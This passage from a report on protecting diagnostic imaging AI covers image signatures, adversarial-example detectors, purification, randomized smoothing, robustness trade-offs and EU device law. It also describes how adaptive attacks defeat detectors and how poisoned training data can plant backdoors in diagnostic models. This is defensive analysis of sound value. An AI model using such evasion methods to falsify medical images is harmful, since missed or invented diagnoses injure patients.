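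Systems that forward images add a further weakness. Under NEMA's rules for secure handling, they remove signatures that their own formatting may have invalidated and then sign the data they were able to verify. An attacker who controls an archive could use this step to sign an altered image, so the recipient also needs to check whose signature it is. Hospitals must also issue and renew the certificates behind the keys. NEMA leaves this to each site, and Eichelberg and colleagues found no accepted standard for automating it.

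These problems are mostly practical. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the radiologist Benoit Desjardins blames manufacturers for not implementing most of DICOM's security features, and advises hospitals to demand them in purchase contracts. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a deadlock in which hospitals don't ask for signatures because few devices support them, so manufacturers have little reason to add them.

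### Detecting suspicious images

A detector checks each image for signs of manipulation and refers suspicious ones to a person. The model's answers on all other images stay the same.

In an early study, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues trained simple detectors on a diagnostic network's *features*, the numbers it calculates internally. The detectors separated altered from genuine images with an AUC above 0.98 on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. The altered images were easy to detect because standard attacks had pushed their features far outside the normal range.

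Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, then built an adaptive attack. It fools the diagnostic network while keeping the features close to those of genuine images. Each pixel could change by only one brightness level, but the detectors' AUC collapsed:

| What the detector uses | Retinal photographs, standard → adaptive attack | Chest X-rays, standard → adaptive attack |
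|---|---|---|
| Density of genuine images with similar features | 0.99 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.73 |
| Distance from the average genuine image (Mahalanobis distance) | 1.00 → 0.06 | 1.00 → 0.00 |
| A separately trained network | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.32 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector ranked altered images as less suspicious than genuine ones. With a larger budget, the attack also defeated most of the detectors when the attacker knew only the diagnostic network's architecture.

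Earlier research on photographs had also defeated detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes how to bypass ten detection methods. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined, several of them detectors. Almost all of the thirteen had withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers, but those attacks were too weak.

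*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) presents a new detector for radiology. It adds faint random noise to an image and checks how much the model's score changes. Noise barely affects the score of a genuine image, but it disrupts an attacker's finely tuned changes, so the score of an attacked image tends to move back towards the original diagnosis. The detector flags an image if the score changes by more than twice the standard deviation for genuine images. Across three networks, three kinds of image and four attacks, it caught 94.8% of successful attacks on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine images.

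The paper claims that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against this method, because noise would destroy the attacker's changes. But its experiments include no adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues had already beaten a detector that relied on the same idea. That detector's designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks on small photographs. Tramèr and colleagues altered each photograph until the model's scores matched those of a genuine one from another class, which cut detection to 17%. When they also optimised the changes to survive random noise, detection fell to 0%. The 2026 detector compares scores by a different rule, so it might do better, but until somebody attacks it in this way, the 94.8% applies only to attackers who don't know about it.

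Some detectors have held up better, such as one in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) that still caught about 85% of successful attacks when its designers attacked it directly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt such results. Suppose a detector accepts genuine images and reliably rejects any change of up to ε that leads the model to a wrong answer. If an attacker changes an image by at most ε/2, a search of all the images within ε/2 of the altered one must find one that the detector accepts, because the original is among them. Any image the search finds is at most ε away from the original, so the model's answer for it must be right.

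A detector that reliably catches perturbations of size up to ε could be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size up to ε/2, although the search this requires would take far too long in practice. A claim of near-perfect detection therefore implies a breakthrough in robust classification.

The halved budget gives detectors an advantage with faint findings. If a tumour is so faint that an attacker can make a diseased image and a healthy one identical, a classifier must be wrong about one of them, but a detector could, in principle, reject the image and send it to a radiologist.

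### False alarms when attacks are rare

How useful an alarm is depends on how common attacks are. If d is the share of attacks the detector catches, f the share of genuine images it wrongly flags, and π the share of images that somebody has manipulated, then

$$P(\text{manipulated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The 2026 detector's averages, d = 94.8% and f = 3.0%, give these results for 100,000 images:

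| Manipulated images | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 948 | 52 | 2,970 | 1 in 4 |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | about 95 | about 5 | 2,997 | 1 in 33 |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | about 3,000 | 1 in 317 |

About 3% of all images would have to be manipulated for half of the alarms to be real. That rate might be plausible for an insurer checking claims from suspicious clinics. In a screening programme with hardly any attacks, staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

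If false alarms on the four images of a mammography examination were independent, the detector would flag 11.5% of untouched examinations.

The loss of diagnostic accuracy depends on whether radiologists read the examinations for which the software withholds its score. AI support raised sensitivity by 6.7 percentage points in the Swedish trial. If radiologists read these examinations without the score, losing that support for 3% of women would lower overall sensitivity by about 0.2 points, and losing it for 11.5% would lower it by about 0.8 points. Both reductions are small compared with most published losses from adversarial training. But if nobody reads the examinations, 3% of patients get no result. In the Swiss screening data, those patients would account for about three of the 109 cancers the software had flagged.

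These estimates assume that false alarms fall evenly on all patients, which is unlikely because noise changes borderline scores the most. In Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's counts for one chest X-ray network, the false alarm rate was 1.8% on the 429 images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. Their totals imply a rate of 5.4% on the other 195. With a detector, doctors may therefore lose the software's help most often in difficult cases.

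### Cleaning the image first

Another defence removes the attacker's changes before the diagnostic model processes the image. The best-known methods add enough random noise to mask those changes, then remove the noise with a *diffusion model*, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images step by step. This usually defeats an attacker who can alter the submitted image but doesn't plan for the cleaning.

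*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) gives a useful standard for such methods. The model should give the right answer for a cleaned adversarial example and should keep its original answer for an image that nobody has altered. Existing methods don't fully meet either condition. *ADBM* (2024) tested diffusion cleaning on CIFAR-10 photographs with a strong adaptive attack that took the whole cleaning process into account:

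| Type of noise removal | Steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (DDPM) | 100 | 90.5% | 45.8% |
| Random (DDPM) | 10 | 84.8% | 41.0% |
| Deterministic (DDIM) | 100 | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| Deterministic (DDIM) | 10 | 92.2% | 41.0% |

Adding more noise before the cleaning steadily raised accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images. The most robust adversarially trained model on the public leaderboard was about as accurate as this defence on clean images and much more accurate under attack (75.3%), although it was tested against different attacks.

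The loss could be more serious in medicine than these averages suggest. A cleaning program can't distinguish a faint pattern added by an attacker from one caused by early disease. If it adds enough noise to hide the pattern, the diffusion model fills the area with whatever its training images make most likely, which in a screening population is healthy tissue. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that existing methods damage too much of an image's meaningful content. That analysis concerns photographs, so a manufacturer would need to measure the effect on scans by comparing sensitivity for small and faint lesions with and without cleaning. Whatever the result, radiologists should see the original image.

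Cleaning also gives no guarantee. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues note that neither a detector nor a denoiser protects the model from a change it misses.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* provides a guarantee against small changes to an image. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The final answer is the diagnosis the model gives most often. A small change to the original image can shift the counts only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

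*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) set out the standard version, which uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For two possible diagnoses, let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that vote for the winner. If an attacker makes a change of Euclidean length r, the winner's share can't fall below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The winner keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which is true for every change shorter than

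$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

R is the *certified radius*. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Testing with a weak attack can inflate a model's measured robust accuracy, but not its certified accuracy.

If σ is 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, and the model classifies 95% of the noisy copies as "diseased", then R = 0.25 × 1.645 = 0.41. On a mammogram of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a change of that length spread evenly would alter each pixel by about a tenth of a brightness level. A change of 4/255 in every pixel has a length of about 16. Certifying against it at the same 95% would require a σ of almost 10, or nearly ten times the full brightness range. Broad outlines might remain visible because noise averages out over large areas, but small or faint findings would disappear.

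The choice of σ therefore sets the trade-off between certified robustness and accuracy. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that raising σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10 increased the average certified radius of correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the model classified fewer images correctly. In tests on photographs, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. When several answers were plausible, the majority could settle on a wrong one, and the same might happen with borderline scans.

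The program can only estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that limits the average loss of certified accuracy from using n copies to about z/√n, where z depends on the accepted risk of a false certificate. For a risk of one in a thousand, z is 3.09, so the loss is up to about 10 percentage points with 1,000 copies and 3 with 10,000. Running a large model 10,000 times per mammogram would take a lot of computation.

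Newer methods are faster and achieve higher certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification almost ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 84.3% at the smallest radius tested and 76.1% at the largest, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method. The radius limits the sum of all changes to the image, and the largest tested was 3. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 would add up to about 48, so the guarantee covers much smaller changes than the usual attack on every pixel makes.

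In October 2026, *CalCErt* (2026) still described research on certified robustness in medical imaging as just beginning. It extends the guarantees to how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, which matters if doctors rely on the confidence score. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applied smoothing to programs that outline organs and lesions. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives extra weight to serious errors and includes a test on skin lesions. A manufacturer could use this approach to get stronger protection against missed melanomas in exchange for weaker protection against false alarms.

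A certificate covers only changes within its radius. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) notes that smoothing gives guarantees against additive changes (numbers added to the pixel values). Erasing a tumour also changes pixel values, but usually by far more than any practical radius.

### Ensembles and an independent reading

An *ensemble* combines the answers of several models. Averaging often improves clean accuracy slightly, so the main drawback is the extra computing time. An ensemble can stop an attack tailored to just one of its models, but attacks often carry over between networks trained on similar images, and an attacker who knows all the models can target their average. Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated were ensembles. Disagreement between the models may be more useful as a reason to refer a case to a doctor,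 although it produces false alarms, as any detector does.

Invisible changes to an image don't affect a doctor's reading of it. Ma and colleagues expected such attacks to have very limited impact on diagnosis when medical experts are involved. If an attacker hides a cancer from the software and the radiologist reads the image as carefully as usual, the patient is roughly as well off as without AI.

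But this works only if the radiologist reads the images independently of the software. A radiologist who has already seen a "normal" tag may look less carefully, and a clinic may assign fewer readers to low-scoring examinations. Vara shows its alerts only after the radiologist's first judgement, but its "normal" tags are visible beforehand. Hiding the tags until the radiologist has decided would give better protection, but the clinic would lose some of the time the software saves.

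Mirsky's experiment with added and removed tumours showed that an independent reading fails against realistic forgeries. Desjardins advises doctors who suspect tampering to check whether a finding also appears in other views of the same scan, and to compare it with earlier images and the patient's history. This could expose tampering if the attacker altered only one image. These checks add little work if doctors do them only when something looks wrong, but a good forgery may not look wrong.

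### Combinations for a hospital device

For screening software that assists radiologists, the best combination is access control, encryption, signatures from the scanner and a radiologist's reading that the software can't influence. None of these changes the model, so its accuracy on unaltered images stays the same. The defences partly cover each other's gaps. Signatures catch the forged tumours that deceive radiologists, who can in turn catch the effects of invisible changes made before an image was signed. The combination requires equipment, administration and reading time, and patients whose images fail the signature check lose AI support.

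A detector can be a useful addition where attacks are common enough to justify the false alarms and a doctor can read the flagged cases. Its threshold should depend on how many cases that doctor can review. Cleaning and smoothing are harder to recommend for tasks that depend on faint findings, at least until tests on full-size scans show how much they reduce sensitivity.

| Remaining attacker | Why the combination may fail | What could still help |
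|---|---|---|
| Clinic or drug trial company that controls the scanner | It can manipulate the measurement or sign a false image | An independent repeat scan, or a doctor outside the organisation |
| Patient or clinic submitting photographs or recordings from an ordinary device | The image may have no trustworthy signature | Comparison with earlier images, or a new recording under supervision |
| Insider with access to a signing key | The false image has a valid signature | Separate access rights and a record of who signed what |
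| Person who poisons the training data | The backdoor is already in the model when the hospital installs it | Checks on the training data, and an independent reading |

Where no doctor reads the images, the main remaining problem is invisible changes made before the images are signed. A detector would stop careless attackers, but an attacker who knows how it works can probably evade it. Protection against such an attacker depends largely on the model's robust accuracy.

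## When a loss of accuracy is worth accepting

When robust accuracy is the main remaining protection against attacks, a manufacturer has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for it. That depends on how common attacks are, which patients they affect, and how much harm each kind of error does.

### The break-even share

Let C be the clean accuracy that a model loses through adversarial training, G the accuracy it gains on attacked images, and π the share of images that attackers alter. The model loses C on the untouched images and gains G on the attacked ones, so the two effects balance when (1 − π)C = πG. The break-even share is therefore

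$$\pi^{*} = \frac{C}{C+G}$$

If attackers alter a smaller share than this, the ordinary model makes fewer errors overall. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, derived the same expression and put the break-even share at about 17% for Mądry's early results on CIFAR-10 photographs. The medical networks that Mouton and colleagues trained give similar values for attacks, and higher ones for degraded images:

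| Images | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy gained on altered images (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, attacked | 12.5 | 57.5 | 18% |
| Retinal scans, attacked | 10.3 | 59.0 | 15% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 12.5 | 20.9 | 37% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 10.3 | 33.2 | 24% |

The robust network would do better on average only if attackers altered more than about 18% of all tissue slides, or 15% of retinal scans, and a laboratory with that many altered slides would have a more serious problem than its choice of model.

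The result depends heavily on C. Clean accuracy fell by only 2 points in the least affected of the five collections, which puts the break-even share there at about 3%. A manufacturer may therefore change the result more by finding a better training method than by finding better evidence about attackers.

Whether the loss is worth accepting also depends on how often attacks succeed. The figures above assume an attacker with full access to the model, which Gerhart and Iyangar call a worst case. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks on tissue slides worked, the ordinary network would still be right about 59% of the time under attack. The robust network could do no better than its clean accuracy of 76%, so the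 gain would be at most 17 points and the break-even share at least 42%. But Finlayson's stand-in attacks on medical images succeeded far more often, so a hospital can't safely assume a 33% limit.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that a model that resists faint pixel changes may still fail when an image generator makes realistic alterations. G could be close to zero for those attacks, in which case no attack rate would justify the loss of clean accuracy.

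### Degraded images

The break-even shares for blur, noise and compression are higher than those for attacks, but they may matter more in practice because these problems occur without an attacker, as when a patient moves or an archive compresses its images too much. A hospital with an old scanner could plausibly find that a third of its images are of poor quality, and it could measure the share.

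The two benefits also add up. If 30% of a laboratory's slides were as degraded as those in the test, the robust network would become the better choice once attackers had altered only about 3.5% of the slides.

But the ordinary networks were not trained on any degraded images. If training them on such images closed half of the gap on degraded tissue slides, the break-even share would rise from 37% to 54%.

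### What the loss means for patients

Average accuracy hides a lot by counting a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose 10,000 women attend a screening programme, 60 of them have cancer, and the clinic recalls every woman the software flags. Adversarial training lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 87% and its specificity from 95% to 93%. These figures are invented, although the prevalence is close to that in the Swiss screening data.

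| | Ordinary model | Robust model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 54 | 52.2 | 1.8 fewer |
| Cancers missed | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 more |
| Healthy women recalled | 497 | 695.8 | 198.8 more |

The robust model misses about two more cancers and recalls about 199 more healthy women. Overall accuracy falls by two points, almost entirely because of these false alarms.

A proper comparison of the models requires a judgement about how many false recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. *Decision-curve analysis* expresses this judgement as a *threshold probability*, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor and patient would want further tests. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of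 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The *net benefit* of a test subtracts the false alarms from the cancers found, at this exchange rate:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} - (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence}) \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here p<sub>t</sub> is the threshold probability. A net benefit of 0.005 is equivalent to finding 50 cancers among 10,000 women with no false alarms.

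There is no agreed figure for how many false alarms in mammography are as bad as one missed cancer. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection* uses probability thresholds from 1% to 30%, and at 1% a missed cancer is as bad as 99 false alarms. In *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) counted findings with less than a 2% chance of malignancy as normal, which would make a missed cancer as bad as 49 false alarms.

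Patients tend to accept many more false positives for each extra cancer found. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to avoid one missed cancer. In the paper's own experiment on CT screening for bowel cancer, 122 patients and professionals accepted a median of 2,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer found. The median was 1,250 for professionals and 4,250 for patients, the highest number the experiment offered.

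People probably did not fully take in these numbers. Each false positive in the experiment led to a colonoscopy, and the researchers had told the patients that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At the overall median, each additional cancer found would come with four or five perforations.

*Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (Pillay, Guitard and colleagues, 2024) reviews 82 studies and finds weak evidence that most women accept at least a few hundred false positives to prevent one death from breast cancer. The number they would accept to avoid one missed cancer should be lower, since not every missed cancer is fatal. On a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, the review estimates an immediate loss in quality of life of 0.03 to 0.04 for a false positive and 0.08 for a cancer that appears between screenings. These figures alone would make a missed cancer only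 two or three times as bad as a false positive, but they leave out the years of life a woman may lose.

### Attackers who choose their targets

Without attacks, the robust model in the screening example is worse at every exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms, because its sensitivity and specificity are both lower. The exchange rate matters under attack, because attackers can choose which of these errors to cause.

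Suppose an attack always fools the ordinary model, while the robust model still gets 60% of attacked images right, roughly as Mouton's networks did. The table gives the net benefit without attacks, in cancers found per 10,000 women, and the number of attacks at which the two models would do equally well. It gives that number separately for attacks that only hide cancers and attacks that only cause false alarms.

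| False recalls as bad as one missed cancer | Net benefit, ordinary model | Net benefit, robust model | Break-even if attackers hide cancers | Break-even if attackers cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 3.5 women | 1,772 women |
| 99 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 6 women | 608 women |
| 49 | 43.9 | 38.0 | 9 women | 463 women |
| 9 | −1.2 | −25.1 | 38 women | 347 women |

If one missed cancer counts as much as 500 false alarms, the robust model becomes the better choice once attackers trying to hide cancers reach three or four women in 10,000. Attackers trying to cause false alarms would have to reach 1,772 in 10,000. If all errors counted equally, the robust model would remain worse even if attackers tried to hide all 60 cancers, because its additional false alarms would outnumber the cancers it kept from being missed.

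A break-even share of 18% of images can therefore be badly misleading for screening. Three or four women are 0.035% of those screened but 6% of those with cancer. Samsinger and colleagues show that if attackers can reach only a share of images below the break-even point, the ordinary model is better whatever they do, and they think the share within reach may be as low as 1%. This is reassuring only if all errors are equally serious, as they assume. In the screening example, an attacker who controlled 1% of the images could hide every cancer.

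This doesn't yet make a case for robust screening software. An attacker would have to know or guess which women have cancer and reach their images before the software analyses them. Raff and colleagues add that anyone able to do this would find it easier to change the medical record. If attackers respond to a robust model by changing the record instead, the patient still gets a false diagnosis, and the software is less accurate for other patients without any benefit.

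### One flaw in many hospitals

Hospitals that use the same device share its weaknesses. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes *universal perturbations*, changes that fool a network when added to any input, so an attacker doesn't need to create a new one for each patient. Repairs may be slow. According to Finlayson and colleagues, most hospitals in 2013 still used a 1978 system of diagnosis codes, although its successor had appeared in 1990.

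The number of hospitals does not change the break-even share by itself, because the loss of clean accuracy also affects every hospital with the device. Even if an attacker altered every tissue slide in all of them, the attack would have to last about 65 days a year to reach the break-even share of 18%.

But a reusable attack costs less per victim, which makes attacks more likely, and it concentrates the errors in a short period. A thousand wrong diagnoses in one week may overwhelm the staff who have to repeat the tests, while the same number spread over several years would not. The formula counts both cases the same, so a health authority that particularly fears a sudden failure has a reason to accept a lower break-even share than the average suggests.

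### Whether deliberate harm should count for more

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an error on an input an attacker chose can have a different impact from a random error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank loan. A customer who receives one by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. They think the cost of the two errors can differ by orders of magnitude.

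If an error under attack is w times as bad as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes C/(C + wG). For tissue slides, it falls from 18% to 2.1% when w is 10, and to 0.2% when w is 100. If attackers altered one slide in 10,000, w would have to be about 2,200 to justify the robust network.

A missed cancer is equally dangerous to the patient whether or not somebody intended it. One argument for giving deliberate errors more weight is that attackers can pick the most harmful error, but the screening table already includes this, so a higher weight would count it twice. The other argument is that people have a stronger claim to protection from malice than from bad luck. Many would agree, but a weight in the thousands means accepting thousands of accidental errors to prevent one deliberate error, which is hard to defend to the patients who would suffer the accidental ones.

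### An unknown attack rate

Nobody knows how often attackers alter medical images. The 2026 guidance from the US medical device regulator (the FDA), *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, rules out estimating the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling, as quoted in Censinet's *FDA cybersecurity guidance risk prioritization steps*. An earlier version, quoted at more length in MedCrypt's *Happy final FDA cybersecurity premarket guidance day to those who celebrate*, tells manufacturers to assess instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

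The break-even calculation is still useful because it doesn't need the attack rate as an input. It gives the attack rate at which the decision would change, and people can then judge whether that rate is believable. Most would not believe a rate of 18% of all tissue slides, but a rate of one in 17 cancers is harder to dismiss at a clinic with an unprotected archive and a determined enemy.

Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions to put a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. If an audit of n images finds no manipulation, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Sixteen slides with no manipulation would be enough to rule out a share of 18%, but ruling out 3.5 hidden cancers per 10,000 women would take about 8,600 examinations. It would be much quicker to check the images of women who turned out to have cancer, including those diagnosed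 after an apparently clear result, because about 50 would be enough.

These audits work only if the auditor can recognise a manipulated image, for instance by comparing it with a signed original. They also cover only past images, and attacks may begin after the audit.

### Triage, second reading and insurance payment

Some triage software clears patients without human review, so nobody catches the cancers it misses. The FDA approved the first diagnostic software that needs no clinician's input in 2018, for diabetic eye disease. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* predicts that the threat from adversarial attacks will grow as hospitals connect AI to automated triage and cloud services.

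The loss of clean accuracy may be more acceptable in triage than the screening example suggests. If a false alarm only means that a radiologist reads the examination, it takes up a few minutes. The manufacturer can then lower the decision threshold of a robust model to recover some of the lost sensitivity, although radiologists will have more examinations to read. Pamova and colleagues show how far a threshold can shift the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Across three mammography systems in Moscow, their method raised the highest sensitivity from 72% to 99%, while the lowest specificity dropped from 75% to 48%. Triage might still be useful after a small shift, but one that large would defeat its purpose.

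The case for robust training is weaker when the model is a second reader supporting a radiologist, because, as Zhou and colleagues noted, the radiologist may catch an attack that uses invisible noise. The cancers a model newly misses after robust training are also more likely to be faint, and the radiologist may miss those too.

Suppose the radiologist catches 90% of the cancers that an attack would hide from either model, but only half of those that the robust model newly misses on genuine images. Attackers would then have to target 12 of the 60 cancers, rather than three, before the robust model prevented more missed cancers than it caused. Counting the additional false recalls would raise both numbers. If the radiologist trusts the software too much to look properly, the threshold moves back towards the one for triage.

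The case for robustness is strongest for a tool that decides insurance payments, because the people who submit the images gain from its errors and a dishonest clinic can alter every image it sends. Finlayson and colleagues describe a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures and went to prison for 22 years. If an insurer had required a model to approve each procedure, such a doctor could have altered borderline images to get approval. An attack rate of 15% or 18% is plausible among claims from suspect clinics.

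A loss of clean accuracy can also do less harm here, provided a doctor promptly reviews each refusal. Without that review, a wrong refusal delays treatment and can be as harmful as a missed diagnosis. The insurer would also need to know how common fraud is among its claims, but research offers limited help. *Artificial intelligence in health insurance fraud detection*, a systematic review, found that relatively few studies use measures suited to data in which fraud is rare.

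An insurer can choose a robust model to guard against fraud without imposing it on the clinic that makes the diagnosis. If one device serves both purposes, the manufacturer would have to weigh fraud against missed disease in a single model. In either case, the manufacturer has to attack its own model to learn G. Under the *Responsible ML* guidance by Wiens and colleagues, as summarised in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), it is unacceptable to deploy a clinical model without any adversarial testing, but not every model has to survive the strongest known attack.

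## What EU law requires of diagnostic AI

EU medical device regulations already require sufficient accuracy, IT security and an acceptable balance between benefit and risk. From 2 August 2028, the AI Act will add a duty that explicitly mentions adversarial examples, but a pending reform could exempt medical devices from this duty before then. No EU rule sets a minimum robust accuracy for diagnostic devices or limits how much clean accuracy a manufacturer may give up for robustness.

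### Risk classes and independent review

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. This includes programs that analyse mammograms, retinal photographs or heart traces. A parallel regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on samples taken from the body, so it governs software that analyses tissue slides.

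Under the MDR, the risk class of diagnostic software depends on the harm that a decision based on it could cause:

| Possible result of a wrong decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

A missed breast cancer can kill, so a literal reading of the classification rule would put mammography software in class III. But under the guidance MDCG 2019-11, the class also depends on how directly the software determines the decision. Software that supports a radiologist can therefore fall into a lower class than software that clears patients by itself. The MDCG is a group of national authorities that the European Commission chairs, and its guidance is not binding. The IVDR has four classes, A to D, and puts products for cancer screening, diagnosis or staging in class C.

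Devices in class IIa or higher, or class B or higher under the IVDR, need a certificate from a notified body. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management and examines the technical documentation for every class III device, but only for a sample of those in classes IIa and IIb. Some products that entered the market under older, less demanding rules may stay there until the end of 2028, or 2029 for certain laboratory tests.

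The manufacturer must also provide clinical evidence and justify how much is enough. For software, the MDCG expects evidence that the output is linked to the disease, that the program computes the output reliably, and that the results are useful in the patients the program is meant for. Studies on stored scans can supply part of this evidence. A test of resistance to manipulation would fit best as evidence of reliable computation. Adversarial training changes a model's sensitivity and specificity, so a manufacturer that adopts it for an existing device has to show the device's clinical performance again.

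### Duties on accuracy and security

Annex I of each regulation lists the safety and performance requirements that every device must meet. These are the most relevant ones in the MDR:

| Section of Annex I | What it requires | How it bears on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | Accuracy, precision and stability sufficient for the intended purpose | Concerns diagnostic performance, without mentioning attackers |
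| 17.1 | Repeatable and reliable performance, and limited harm if a single fault occurs | Mainly concerns accidental problems |
| 17.2 | State-of-the-art software development, including information security | Could include attacks on the model, if experts regard such tests as standard |
| 17.4 | Minimum IT security measures for running the software | Makes it harder to reach the images |
| 18.8 | Protection, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could disrupt the device | Covers intruders, but hardly a clinic that alters its own images |

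The IVDR has similar requirements but is more specific about accuracy, naming diagnostic sensitivity, diagnostic specificity and predictive values. Neither regulation sets a minimum for any of these. Whether accuracy is "sufficient" depends on the device's purpose, so two mammography products with sensitivities of 87% and 90% could both comply.

Manufacturers also have to run a risk management system that identifies known and foreseeable hazards. Researchers have published attacks on medical image models since 2018, so manufacturers would find it hard to argue that manipulation is unforeseeable. They therefore have to analyse the risk, although they may conclude that it is small or that another safeguard deals with it.

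Under Annex I, the manufacturer must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally inform and train users about the remaining risks. Adversarial training is a design measure, while a detector is a protective measure. A warning that somebody might tamper with the images cannot replace a suitable design measure.

### The benefit-risk rule

Section 2 of Annex I sets the most important limit on these duties. Wherever the annex requires a manufacturer to reduce risks as far as possible, it means as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer therefore does not have to adopt a safety measure that does patients more harm than good. The IVDR contains the same rule.

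In the invented screening programme, adversarial training led to about two more missed cancers and 199 more false recalls among 10,000 women. If one missed cancer counts as much as 99 false recalls, the total harm equals about four missed cancers. The robust model offsets this harm only if attackers target about six or more women with cancer. The threshold is higher than four because the model would still miss some of the cancers attackers try to hide. A manufacturer with good reasons to expect fewer attacks could argue that adversarial training would worsen the benefit-risk ratio, and that the MDR therefore doesn't require it.

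The regulation doesn't specify how many false recalls are equivalent to one missed cancer or how to estimate the attack rate. The manufacturer has to make these judgements and persuade the notified body that they are reasonable. Less favourable assumptions could lead to the opposite conclusion about the same device, particularly if no doctor reads the images.

The rule helps a manufacturer much less if it neglects encryption or signature checks. These measures do not change the model's answers on genuine images, so the only harm to weigh against them is that the software occasionally rejects a patient's image, and Section 2 has no exception for cost.

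Each individual risk must be as low as the rule demands, and the benefits of the device as a whole must also outweigh its remaining risks. A model that misses too many ordinary cancers would still fail the second requirement, however robust it is.

### Guidance on cybersecurity

MDCG 2019-16, the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on cybersecurity, explains how to apply the security requirements in Annex I. Under the guidance, manufacturers should design security in from the start, assess security risks together with safety risks, and keep looking for vulnerabilities after the device is on the market. They share responsibility for security with hospitals and the firms that install the equipment.

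According to the guidance, security measures can themselves endanger patients. Access control helps stop intruders from changing a device's settings, but if it is very strict, it may also keep a doctor out in an emergency. The same reasoning applies to adversarial training.

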